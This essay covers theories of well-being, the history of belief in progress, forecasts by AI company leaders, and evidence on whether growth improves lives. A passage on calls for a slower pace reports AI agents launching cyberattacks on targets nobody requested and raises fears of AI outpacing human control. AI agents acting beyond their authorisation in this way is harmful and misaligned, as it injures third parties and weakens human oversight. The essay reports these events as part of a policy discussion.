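# Progress, the Good Life and Artificial Intelligence

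## What progress and a good life mean

Arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is good for humanity depend on two much older philosophical questions: what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, and what it would take for human life in general to have improved. People can agree about everything that AI systems will be able to do and still disagree about whether to welcome them. Two friends might both expect machines to take over most paid work. One regards work as a burden people accept to get the things they enjoy, so she looks forward to the change. The other believes that doing something hard and useful is a large part of living well, so he dreads it. More evidence about the machines would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether work is part of a good life.

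### Well-being

Philosophers use the word *well-being* for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a person's well-being consists of whatever is ultimately good *for* her, and both halves of that phrase exclude something. Money drops out because it is good only for the sake of what it buys. The serenity of a Vermeer painting drops out too: it is a kind of goodness, but it does the painting no good. (Someone who looks at the painting may benefit, which is a different matter.)

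People most often confuse well-being with happiness, which itself has several meanings. Some writers mean a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. The Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit research group, lists rival meanings, including a person's emotional state and her satisfaction with her life. Happiness in one of these senses may be all there is to a life going well, but that claim needs an argument, and nobody can argue for or against it while using one word for both happiness and well-being.

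Meaning and moral goodness are more clearly distinct from well-being. A political prisoner who refuses to name his friends may lead a life that he finds meaningful and everyone else admires, but that goes terribly for him. Aristotle thought that the virtuous choice always serves the chooser's interest too, but he spent much of the *Nicomachean Ethics* trying to show this.

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) divides theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire and objective list theories, and most philosophers have kept this division.

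*Hedonism* is the theory that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. People hold it because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoyed it. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, valued an experience mainly by its intensity and duration. Suppose a soul in heaven must choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels one very faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. By Bentham's measure, a long enough oyster life is better than the human one, but many people say they would refuse it however long it lasted. J. S. Mill argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know both higher and lower pleasures prefer the higher. His critics have long asked whether someone who ranks pleasures by their nobility is still a hedonist. The main objection to every version of hedonism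 is that it implies a lifetime of convincing illusion, such as Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine would provide, is as good as the real life it imitates.

*Desire theory* holds that well-being is getting what one wants, or would want if well informed. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), if you want to have climbed Everest, merely believing that you have is not enough. One attraction of the theory is that it explains what is missing from a life of illusion. Economists adopted it for a more practical reason, which is that they could not measure pleasure directly but could observe people's choices. The simplest version counts whatever a person wants now. Since people want things in haste and in ignorance, more careful versions give priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, or count only the desires a person would still have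 if fully informed. Even then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person must actually have the desire. On this theory, an adviser who gives you something you don't want, but would want if you knew more, has not yet done you any good. The main objection is that the theory gets the explanation backwards, since a novelist wants to write a great book because she thinks it is worth writing, and her wanting to write it does not make it worthwhile.

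*Objective list theory* holds that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The case for it rests on direct judgement. If two lives contain equal amounts of pleasure and satisfied desire, but only one has real friends and true beliefs, most people think the life with them is better. The main objection is that it seems élitist to tell people that they benefit from things they neither enjoy nor want. Some list theorists respond by adopting a hybrid view, on which friendship benefits you only if you also enjoy it or want it. Others reply that a theory can be élitist and true. Accepting an objective list does not require anyone to favour forcing the items on people. Someone can have a demanding idea of the good life and a strict liberal view of what the state may do about it, and personal autonomy may itself be on the list.

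*Perfectionism* is the theory that a good life develops and exercises characteristic human abilities well. Philosophers often class it with the list theories, but its appeal is that it explains why things belong on the list. For example, it holds that knowledge is good for people because coming to know things is part of human nature. Critics object that being an excellent example of a human being differs from having a life that goes well for you.

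Each theorist must explain both which things are good for people and what makes them good. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both approve of dinner with old friends, the hedonist because it is pleasant and the desire theorist because the guests wanted to be there. For most of history this difference mattered little in practice, because people mostly enjoy their friends, want to keep them, and use tact and imagination to do so. It starts to matter when a technology provides the pleasure, the satisfied desire or the use of such abilities without the other two.

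### What a claim of progress contains

Progress is change for the better. To claim progress is to claim that something changed, that the change was an improvement by some standard, and that something caused it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* raises similar questions for every theorist of progress: how they conceive of human well-being, what they think causes the long-term improvement, and what evidence they have for that cause.

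Any part of a claim of progress can be false even if the rest is true. Take the claim that the internet has made people better informed. An opponent may deny that people know more than they did. She may accept that they know more but deny that they are better off, given what they gave up. Or she may accept both points but credit schools rather than the internet. The cause matters because it affects what we should expect next. If an improvement was luck, there is no reason to count on more of it.

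People who claim progress most often leave out the standard by which they judge it. In *Précis*, a summary of her book on progress and regression, Rahel Jaeggi (2025) accepts that antibiotics and digital communication are undeniable advances but denies that they automatically amount to moral or social progress. Inventions can also make claims of progress in other areas look proven when they are not. In the late seventeenth century, the French writers Fontenelle and Perrault argued that modern authors surpassed the ancients because each age builds on what earlier ages left it. Nisbet reports in *The Idea of Progress* that the later critic Georges Sorel found this argument circular, since its defenders inferred progress from Molière's superiority to Aeschylus and justified that superiority by saying that mankind is always progressing. Building on earlier work is a good reason to expect better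 astronomy but a much weaker reason to expect better plays, and it does not show whether people who have both live better.

Stating a standard is not enough to judge progress if the standard has several parts. Suppose a mild setback forces someone to take stock, and she becomes less content for a while but runs her own life more deliberately. If contentment and autonomy have no common scale, there may be no answer to whether her life has improved. The comparison is harder for a whole society because gains and losses fall on different people. To judge whether a country that grows richer and less equal has made progress, someone has to decide how much equality the extra wealth is worth.

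### The rise and fall of confidence in progress

Nisbet, a historian of ideas, traces belief in progress back to the Greeks, although other scholars dispute that. He credits the first full statement of it to Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a theology student and later finance minister of France, who addressed the Sorbonne on the subject in December 1750. Turgot's version covered manners, laws, institutions and the economy as well as the arts and sciences. His admirer the Marquis de Condorcet, writing over a few weeks while hiding from the Jacobin police, divided history into nine epochs, with a tenth still to come in which people would enjoy equality, liberty and justice. Both men explained progress by arguing that free institutions let talented people do science, and that the growth of science in turn strengthens freedom. They allowed for setbacks, and thought that even war and conquest could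 help by uniting scattered peoples. Neither carefully defined the well-being that progress was meant to increase.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a contemporary of Turgot, accepted that knowledge had grown but doubted that it had made people better off. In a passage that the website Human Progress quotes, he wrote that the sciences and arts had "added nothing to our true happiness" and had corrupted people's souls. In his later *Discourse on the Origins of Inequality*, he argued that people were happiest in an intermediate age of families and villages, before private property, farming and metalworking made it possible for some to exploit others. Many readers think he wanted a return to the state of nature, but Nisbet counts him among the believers in progress because Rousseau thought a just political order could reverse the decline.

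Kant conceded a good deal to Rousseau in his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. He wrote that Europeans were cultured and perhaps too civilised, but far from moral, and that as long as states kept preparing for war, Rousseau was "not far wrong" to prefer the savages. Kant thought progress was driven by what he called unsocial sociability. People need company but also want their own way, so they compete for rank, and the competition draws out talents that would have stayed hidden if they had lived as contented shepherds. Over many generations, the damage they do each other pushes them towards the rule of law, first within states and then between them.

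In the essay, Kant measures progress by the development of human capacities, which he knew could diverge from well-being. He thought nature's only concern was that man should make himself worthy of living well, not that he should live well. His confidence in progress is also conditional. The idea that history follows a plan may serve as a "guiding thread" and give people hope, and holding it may help to bring the planned result about. Scholars dispute how conditional his confidence is, since elsewhere in the essay he writes of nature's secret plan as if he believed in it. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* favours the modest reading, on which progress is possible for creatures who reason well under good institutions, but not guaranteed.

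G. W. F. Hegel and Karl Marx thought progress was inevitable. For Hegel, history is the process by which Spirit, the rational principle of the world, realises freedom. He thought people in the ancient East knew that one man is free, the Greeks and Romans knew that some are, and the people of the German world knew that all are. Marx also saw history as progress through conflict, but he thought a society's technology and material resources drove it, not Spirit. In his view, when these outgrow the existing rules of property, the class that loses under those rules overthrows them, as merchants had overthrown feudalism and workers would overthrow capitalism. Marx wrote that the process moves with "iron necessity", though some of his followers prefer passages in which he leaves people more choice. Both accounts also treat progress as global, with one history for all of humanity and each nation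 at an earlier or later stage of it.

This confidence lasted into the Great Depression, when the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd returned to Muncie, Indiana, and found the townspeople's faith in progress as strong as it had been ten years before. Among philosophers, the two world wars, the Holocaust and nuclear weapons destroyed that faith. The historian Carl Becker, whom The Roots of Progress quotes, was already writing after the First World War that the doctrine was discredited. Theodor Adorno, a German Jew in exile, was revolted by the thought that a Hegelian could treat the murder of millions of Jews as an interlude in a story that ends well. Writers from the former colonies added that European governments had used a story of progress that made Europe the standard to justify ruling other peoples.

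The catastrophes are strong evidence against a law of steady improvement, but they do not show that nothing ever improves. The postcolonial writers challenge the standard used to judge improvement, and their challenge would stand even if the twentieth century had been peaceful. Most philosophers who still defend progress have conceded something to both criticisms. They say that progress is possible but never inevitable, and that it is local, meaning that one society may improve while another does not, and one part of a society's life may improve while another part gets worse.

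Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science who taught at Columbia University, also defines progress without a final goal. He distinguishes "progress to" a goal from "progress from" a problem. According to an abstract of a lecture he gave at Temple University, you make progress by solving some of the problems of your present state, and you need not be getting closer to anything. Bakshi's *Aimless Progress* describes scientific progress in the same way, judging a development by the difference it makes to where science now stands. The idea suits medicine well, since a doctor can cure malaria without a picture of perfect health, and people who agree on no utopia can agree that malaria is bad. But it still requires a standard, because calling something a problem is a judgment. (Kitcher looks to the people affected and counts a situation as a moral problem, at least at first sight, if somebody resents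 it.) Someone who thinks hard work is part of a good life will not accept that its disappearance solved a problem.

### What technology can do to a good

A technology can supply more of a good, change how people obtain it, or change what people value. The history of keeping in touch includes all three. Cheap postage let people send more letters. The telephone let friends talk without writing. No letter-writer in 1850 would have expected an answer within the hour, but once messages became instant, many people came to expect one and to feel neglected without it.

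Theories of well-being mostly agree about changes that give people more of a good thing. They disagree about changes in how people obtain it. If all that matters is the pleasure of hearing from a friend, it makes no difference what either person had to do for it, but a perfectionist cares which abilities they used. When a technology changes what people value, it also changes the standard for judging progress. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this was normal, since people's aims change as they make progress, and he concluded that nobody can predict where progress leads. But it is then unclear whether to judge the change by the values people had before or the ones they have now. This problem is hardest for desire theorists, because counting satisfied desires doesn't show whether a person got what she originally wanted or adjusted her desires to fit what she got.

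People also build AI systems with the ideas of optimisation and proxies in mind. *Optimisation* is choosing whatever scores highest on a stated objective. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a good that is hard to measure. Economists treat well-being through a chain of proxies. Satisfied preferences stand in for well-being, choices stand in for preferences, and the money people will pay stands in for the strength of the choice. Each substitution is imperfect. People choose in ignorance, and a poor man who badly needs a coat may offer less for it than a rich man who rather likes it. A proxy can still be useful if it rises and falls with the good it represents. Optimisation tests that relationship severely because it selects the highest-scoring option, whose score may come from the good itself or from some way of scoring well without it.

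### An example: letters to a friend

Anna and Ruth have been close since school, and Anna has written to Ruth every month since Ruth moved abroad. The letters are short, often late and rather flat. Then Anna begins giving an AI system a few notes about her month. The system writes a page, and Anna reads it, changes a word or two, and sends it under her own name. The new letters are better by any ordinary test. They are punctual and funny, and they always include a question about Ruth's mother. Ruth does not know about the system, and she writes longer replies than before.

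A hedonist adds up feelings. Anna has gained an evening a month that she used to spend frowning at a blank page, and she enjoys Ruth's long replies. She has lost whatever pleasure she took in going back over her month with Ruth in mind, which may have been more than she noticed. The secret does her no harm unless it bothers her or Ruth finds out, and then it might do a great deal. So far Anna has probably gained more pleasure than she has lost. But hedonists point out that people who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it, and that we enjoy our pursuits most when we care about them for their own sake. If the letters become a chore that Anna gets done to receive warm replies, she may enjoy the replies less after a year or two.

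For a desire theorist, whether the change is good for Anna depends on what she wants. If she wants Ruth to have a cheerful letter on the first of the month, she now gets that more reliably than before. If she wants Ruth to know her through her own words, that desire has gone unfulfilled since the first machine-written page, even if she feels fine, because a desire has to be satisfied in fact. Anna very likely wants both, and a free evening too. A theorist who gives priority to desires about a whole life will give more weight to her wish to be a certain kind of friend than to her wish for a free evening. One who focuses on informed desires will ask whether Anna would still choose to use the machine if she could see the friendship in ten years' time.

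An objective list theorist asks how much friendship there now is. Anna has gained some if friendship consists partly in regular contact, but she has lost some if it consists partly in attention and in knowing one another, because she thinks about Ruth less and the Anna whom Ruth is getting to know is wittier than the real one. That loss counts even if neither woman minds. The theorist must weigh it against whatever Anna does with her evenings, which might be learning Italian or sitting with her father. The result also depends on what Anna would have done without the machine. If she had been about to stop writing altogether, its help may have saved the friendship, and it would be strange to tell her that the letters were a loss.

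The perfectionist judges Anna most harshly. Finding words for what happened to you and imagining how they will strike someone far away are human abilities, and Anna has stopped using them. The letters are better, but this doesn't count in her favor because she didn't exercise the skill they show. A perfectionist might say she had gained if she had challenged the drafts, thrown most of them out and learned from the rest, but changing a word or two exercises her abilities very little.

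Whether Anna is treating Ruth well is a separate question about moral goodness. It may be wrong to let a friend believe you wrote something you didn't, even if it leaves both of you better off.

The example also involves a claim of progress. The AI system changed Anna's letters, and the fact that they are better seems enough to call the change progress. But Ruth valued more than the quality of a letter. For years, a good letter was also a fair sign that Anna had been thinking about her, because Anna could not write one otherwise. Now that the system does the writing, the letters can keep improving while Anna thinks about Ruth less and less. If Ruth's other friends start using it too, she may stop taking fluent letters as a sign of thought and begin to treasure clumsy ones. If that happens, the technology will have changed what she values in a letter as well as how Anna produces one.

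## Progress as growing wealth, health and knowledge

Unlike Anna's letters, most of what technology has given people doesn't depend on effort or authenticity for its value. A vaccine that saves a child from measles is just as valuable if it took no effort to receive. Advocates of economic growth start from goods like these. They hold that progress is mainly growth in what people can know, make and afford, and that most other improvements in human life either follow from this growth or are much easier to achieve with it.

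### The case for growth

Hayek gave what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "common sense" account of progress, in which people make progress when they find practices and institutions that better satisfy their desires. His main example is trade. When people can exchange goods, each of them can specialise, and together they produce more than they could separately. They don't have to agree about what is worth having, since a baker can sell the same bread to monks and to gamblers. Hayek accepted that trade also widens inequalities of wealth and status, so a society's material gains may bring some moral harm.

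In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that small differences in growth rates matter greatly because growth compounds. An economy that grows by 1 per cent a year is 2.7 times its original size after a century, while one that grows by 2 per cent is 7.2 times. Voters might hardly notice the difference in any one year, but it transforms the lives of their great-grandchildren. Cowen uses this to address the problem of comparing gains and losses that have no common scale. If two policies leave a country about equally rich, there may be no answer to which is better. If one leaves it several times richer than the other, he thinks that policy will eventually be better for almost anything people care about, including medicine, art and help for the poor. He adds that growth must be sustainable and achieved without violating basic human rights, and his measure of wealth includes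 leisure, unpaid work at home and a decent environment.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, relies on the historical record instead. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he points out that nearly everyone prefers life to death, health to sickness and knowledge to ignorance. Researchers can measure these things, and most of the measures have improved over the last two centuries. Pinker's approach has the advantage of not having to choose a theory of well-being. But his graphs can include only what somebody thought to measure, and they don't show how to weigh one good against another.

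If growth matters this much, people know surprisingly little about how to cause it. Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and Cowen made this complaint in *We Need a New Science of Progress* (2019). They wanted researchers to study why some places and periods advanced much faster than others, and to use the findings to speed up progress, as doctors use biology to treat patients. Jason Crawford, the founder of The Roots of Progress, has since defended what he calls techno-humanism, which takes human life and well-being as the standard and values technology because it serves them. This answers critics who suspect the movement of valuing technology for its own sake, and it commits Crawford to opposing technology that makes human life worse.

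The case appeals to people with very different theories of well-being. Suppose a town becomes rich enough to pipe clean water to every house, and its children stop dying of diarrhoea. A hedonist counts the pain and grief avoided and the years of pleasure the children will have. A desire theorist sees a gain because almost nobody wanted anything more than for those children to live. Money also suits her theory in general, because people can spend it on whatever they want. A list theorist values the friendships and learning the children will now have time for, as well as the knowledge that made the water safe. A perfectionist must also count this as a gain, because the children have to be alive to exercise their abilities.

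These theorists all still support growth as a means, though list theorists value knowledge for itself. They agree only as long as more wealth brings more of what each of them thinks is good. The Human Development Index, which combines income with schooling and lifespan, exists partly because we can't assume that it will.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who worked in biology before running the AI company Anthropic, is most confident about medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and directs laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed. He expects that within five to ten years of its arrival, such a system could make as much progress in biology as humans would have made in fifty to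 a hundred.

Amodei bases this on how biology advances. He thinks that more than half of its progress comes from a few powerful tools and ideas, about one a year, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. If enough talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as fast, and AI supplied the researchers, a decade would produce a century's worth. This assumes that a shortage of talent is what holds the discoveries back. Amodei argues that it is, because the same few scientists tend to make them, often on scrappy projects that nobody thought promising. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.

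This is suggestive, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. CRISPR seems obvious now that someone has found a use for it, and there is no record of the bacterial oddities that turned out to be useless. Some evidence also suggests that discoveries do not increase in proportion to the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research effort had risen steeply in several fields while the rate of improvement stayed flat or fell. Amodei could reply that AI would provide better researchers, not just more of them.

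Amodei does not think intelligence can overcome everything. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test because their accelerators supply too little data. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable however clever the forecaster is, the laws of physics limit what anyone can build, and people are slow to change their habits and laws. For these reasons he is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent because millions of AI researchers could pursue separate discoveries at the same time, but within each line of work one experiment often has to finish before the next can begin.

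Clinical trials seem likely to slow progress most. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, and the statistics partly support this. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, and he thinks they should have taken about two. But a powerful drug may still have harms that take years to appear or are too rare for a small trial to detect. Drugs against ageing are even harder to test, because researchers can't wait decades to see who lives longer. They would need a biomarker, a measurable sign of how far a body has aged, that improves only when ageing slows. Otherwise they might develop a drug that improves the biomarker without helping the patient.

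Amodei also predicts reliable treatment or prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, a possible fall of 95 per cent in cancer deaths and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he has no rigorous method for these predictions, and some go further than the trends he cites. He says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate they would fall by 64 per cent in fifty years, 87 per cent in a hundred and 95 per cent in almost 150. His lifespan forecast extends the twentieth century's rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75, though he concedes that most of that rise came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. Saving a girl from diphtheria may add seventy years to her life without slowing her ageing. He defends the forecast by saying that smooth trends usually have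 a mixture of causes, and that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent.

He is less sure that poor countries would share in the gains. He puts income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched only the developed world. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries in five to ten years. He also offers a "dream scenario" in which their economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. The best precedent he can find is about 10 per cent, which several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century.

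Amodei says that annual growth of 20 per cent would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from $2,000, income per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. It would therefore come close to China's level only at the end of the period, and only if the population stopped growing. He also warns that corruption and weak institutions could hinder this growth, and that automation may make it harder for countries that have not yet industrialised to develop as East Asia did.

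He is less confident still about politics and work. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it would improve propaganda and surveillance too. In the long run he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense. He thinks people will find meaning without paid work more easily than they will find a new way to share out income, and he suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

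### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more interested in how AI might speed up its own development. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes that ideas and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both and good governance, he argues, people could in theory have anything else. He writes that AI agents that do real intellectual work arrived in 2025, that systems that reach new insights would probably follow in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the physical world might follow in 2027.

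After that he expects several processes to reinforce themselves. AI helps researchers build better AI. The money it earns pays for more data centres. If people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots might then dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots and chips. As machines take over building data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity.

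Altman mentions fewer obstacles than Amodei. He imagines AI doing a decade of AI research in a year, or even a month. Many experiments in that field run on computers, whereas medical researchers may have to wait for mice to age. In a post from September 2025, he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI either work out how to cure cancer or provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. If Amodei is right about experiments, no amount of computing power could cure cancer by itself.

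He does admit that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and he says the benefits depend on two further achievements. First, developers must get AI systems to pursue what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at detecting a user's short-term preferences and exploits them at the expense of what she wants for her life. Then society must make advanced AI cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. He hopes that growing wealth will make new policies affordable, but he doesn't say which policies he favours.

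Both men run companies that stand to profit if people believe them. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a newsletter that shares Altman's enthusiasm for growth, still describes him as "hardly a disinterested observer" and asks whether his timeline is too short. Amodei says he had previously written so little about AI's benefits partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist. Their interests are a reason to check their claims, and claims about what AI has already done are easier to check than claims about what it might do.

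### What AI has done for science and medicine

Amodei's forecast for medicine cannot be tested yet, because the five to ten years it covers begin only when powerful AI exists. In 2024 he thought powerful AI might come as early as 2026. In a later essay, he still expected it to be a year or two away, provided that more computing power kept producing better models.

The best-tested achievement in science came from a much narrower system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Outsiders tested it in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020, many of AlphaFold's predictions came close to the laboratory results. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape can help chemists design a drug,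 but they still have to find out whether it is safe and effective.

In medicine, randomised trials provide the most reliable evidence. Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women who came for breast screening to have their scans read by radiologists either in the standard way or with AI. The radiologists who used AI found more cancers and had far less reading to do. Finding more cancers helps a woman only if earlier treatment benefits her, and screening always finds a few cancers that would never have caused any trouble.

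AI drug design is at an earlier stage. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on that target. In a small randomised trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while patients on a placebo lost some. The trial lasted twelve weeks and mainly tested safety, so larger and longer studies need to confirm the benefit.

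Altman's remark that scientists report being two or three times more productive is much weaker evidence. He doesn't say how they measured it, and a scientist who writes code and papers twice as fast doesn't necessarily discover twice as much. So far the checked results show AI speeding up only particular steps in research and care, whereas Amodei's argument requires it to run the whole process.

### The call for a slower pace

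By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) repeated his hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but gave two reasons to slow down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to control them. He was also alarmed by an incident connected with the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed starting with external evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide.

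Advocates of growth have reason to worry about delay. About 150,000 people die every day. If AI would eventually prevent even a tenth of those deaths, postponing that by a year would result in more than five million additional deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a catastrophe could do far more harm than a year's delay, and Cowen's argument is for sustainable growth. Someone who accepts it can support a delay that makes disaster sufficiently less likely.

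People who agreed about the danger still objected to Amodei's answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answered a different worry, that building AI is a gamble with fixed odds, by arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he now proposed legislation that might include a 60-to-90-day wait before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still rejected a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable", while Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to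 control.

### Whether richer societies live better lives

The case for growth is strongest on health. Worldwide life expectancy is now in the low seventies, and people in rich countries generally live longer than people in poor ones. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston showed that extra income goes with large gains in life expectancy among poor countries and small gains among rich ones. He also found that people lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s at the same level of income. Something besides income must have helped, most likely better medical and public health knowledge. This supports growth advocates who emphasize knowledge as well as wealth, and it suggests that a cheap vaccine could do more for a poor country than several years of ordinary growth. There is still much to do, since hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty and about five million children die each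 year before they turn five.

Whether wealth also makes people happier is less clear. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people within a country reported more happiness than poorer people. Yet Americans as a whole had not become clearly happier after the Second World War, although their incomes had grown a great deal. This is known as *Easterlin's paradox*. He argued that people judge their incomes against those of others, so they may not become happier when everyone's income rises together.

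Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using surveys from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction rises with income about as steeply between countries as within them. If people cared mainly about their place among their neighbours, as Easterlin argued, a rich country should be little more satisfied than a poor one, since each has people at the top and the bottom. Easterlin's defenders reply that rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides income, so one has to look at whether people become more satisfied as their own country grows richer. The evidence for that is weaker, and even Stevenson and Wolfers regard the United States as a country where happiness failed to rise with income.

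China's growth is a more worrying precedent for an AI boom. Easterlin and colleagues, in *China's Life Satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012), found no overall increase in satisfaction over two decades in which income per person grew several-fold. Satisfaction fell at first and then partly recovered. They linked the fall to unemployment and the loss of social protection as state firms laid off workers. If they are right, losing secure jobs can cancel out much of what people gain from a richer economy.

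The studies also measure different things. Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of their life as a whole, which is closer to what concerns a desire theorist than a hedonist. Matthew Killingsworth instead used a phone app to ask employed Americans how they felt at random moments of the day. He found that good feelings kept rising with income, although Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had earlier found that they levelled off at around $75,000 a year. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral party. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), they concluded that feelings level off only for roughly the unhappiest fifth of people and keep improving with income for most others. The earlier survey had missed this because its questions detected misery better than they separated the fairly happy from the very happy. The effect of income is small compared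 with the differences between people on the same income. The study also compares people at different incomes, so it doesn't show what would happen if everyone became richer together.

Each doubling of income raises life satisfaction by about the same amount, and momentary feelings follow roughly the same pattern. In symbols, satisfaction = *a* + *b* × ln(income), where *b* measures how strongly satisfaction responds to income. Under this formula, a doubling always adds *b* × ln 2, so an extra $2,000 does as much for someone with an income of $2,000 as an extra $75,000 does for someone with an income of $75,000.

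Income doubles in about 35 years at 2 per cent growth, about 7 at 10 per cent, and less than 4 in Amodei's dream scenario of 20 per cent. A country growing at 10 per cent would therefore double its income almost five times in the 35 years that ordinary growth takes to double it once. If the relation between income and satisfaction held, an AI boom could raise satisfaction a great deal within one working life. But the relation describes differences between people and countries under ordinary conditions, and nobody knows whether it would hold for growth that fast.

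Even if it did, the result would depend on who received the money. Suppose ten people each earn $50,000. If all their incomes double, each gets the benefit of one doubling. If one of them receives the whole $500,000 increase instead, average income still doubles, but the average gain in satisfaction is only about a third as large. The logarithmic relation is therefore an equally good reason to want growth and to care about how it is distributed, especially between rich and poor countries.

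Rising expectations may reduce the gain further. Altman observes that people soon go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He thinks this is harmless because capabilities will rise as fast as expectations. For a hedonist that may not be enough, since a person whose expectations rise as fast as her possessions may feel no better than before. Growth that removes pain and early death is less affected than growth that provides a nicer car, because people do not simply get used to severe pain or to losing a child.

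People in poor countries tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people in rich countries, but more likely to say that their lives have meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener reported this in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), using Gallup surveys from well over a hundred countries that asked people whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Greater religious belief in poor countries seemed to account for much of the difference. A yes-or-no question is a crude measure, and the finding does not show that poverty gives life meaning or that wealth removes it. But if countries tend to become less religious as they grow richer, growth could weaken one source of meaning while it raises satisfaction.

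The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025, surveyed about 200,000 people in some two dozen countries and territories on their happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Richer countries did not always score higher. Indonesia came near the top and Japan at the bottom, and some rich countries did well on finances but poorly on meaning and relationships. Part of the gap may come from how people answer surveys, since people in Japan may rate similar lives more modestly than people in Indonesia do. The researchers plan to survey the same people again each year, which should show whether those whose finances improve also gain in other parts of their lives.

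## Progress as wider freedom: the capability approach

Measures of income and surveys of satisfaction can both miss how people live. A country may be rich while many of its people cannot read or see a doctor, and a very poor person may still say she is content. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, proposed judging lives by what people are really free to do and be. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argues that a society develops by widening these freedoms, and that wealth is one of several means to them.

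### From resources to real opportunities

Sen liked to explain his view with a bicycle, which is a *resource*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for the personal, social and environmental conditions that affect what people can do with their resources. To ride her bicycle to the next town, a woman needs working legs, a passable road and neighbours who will let women cycle. If she has all of these, she has a *capability*, a real opportunity to do or be something she has reason to value. If she then rides to town, her travelling is a *functioning*, something she actually does or is. Whether she enjoys the ride is a separate matter.

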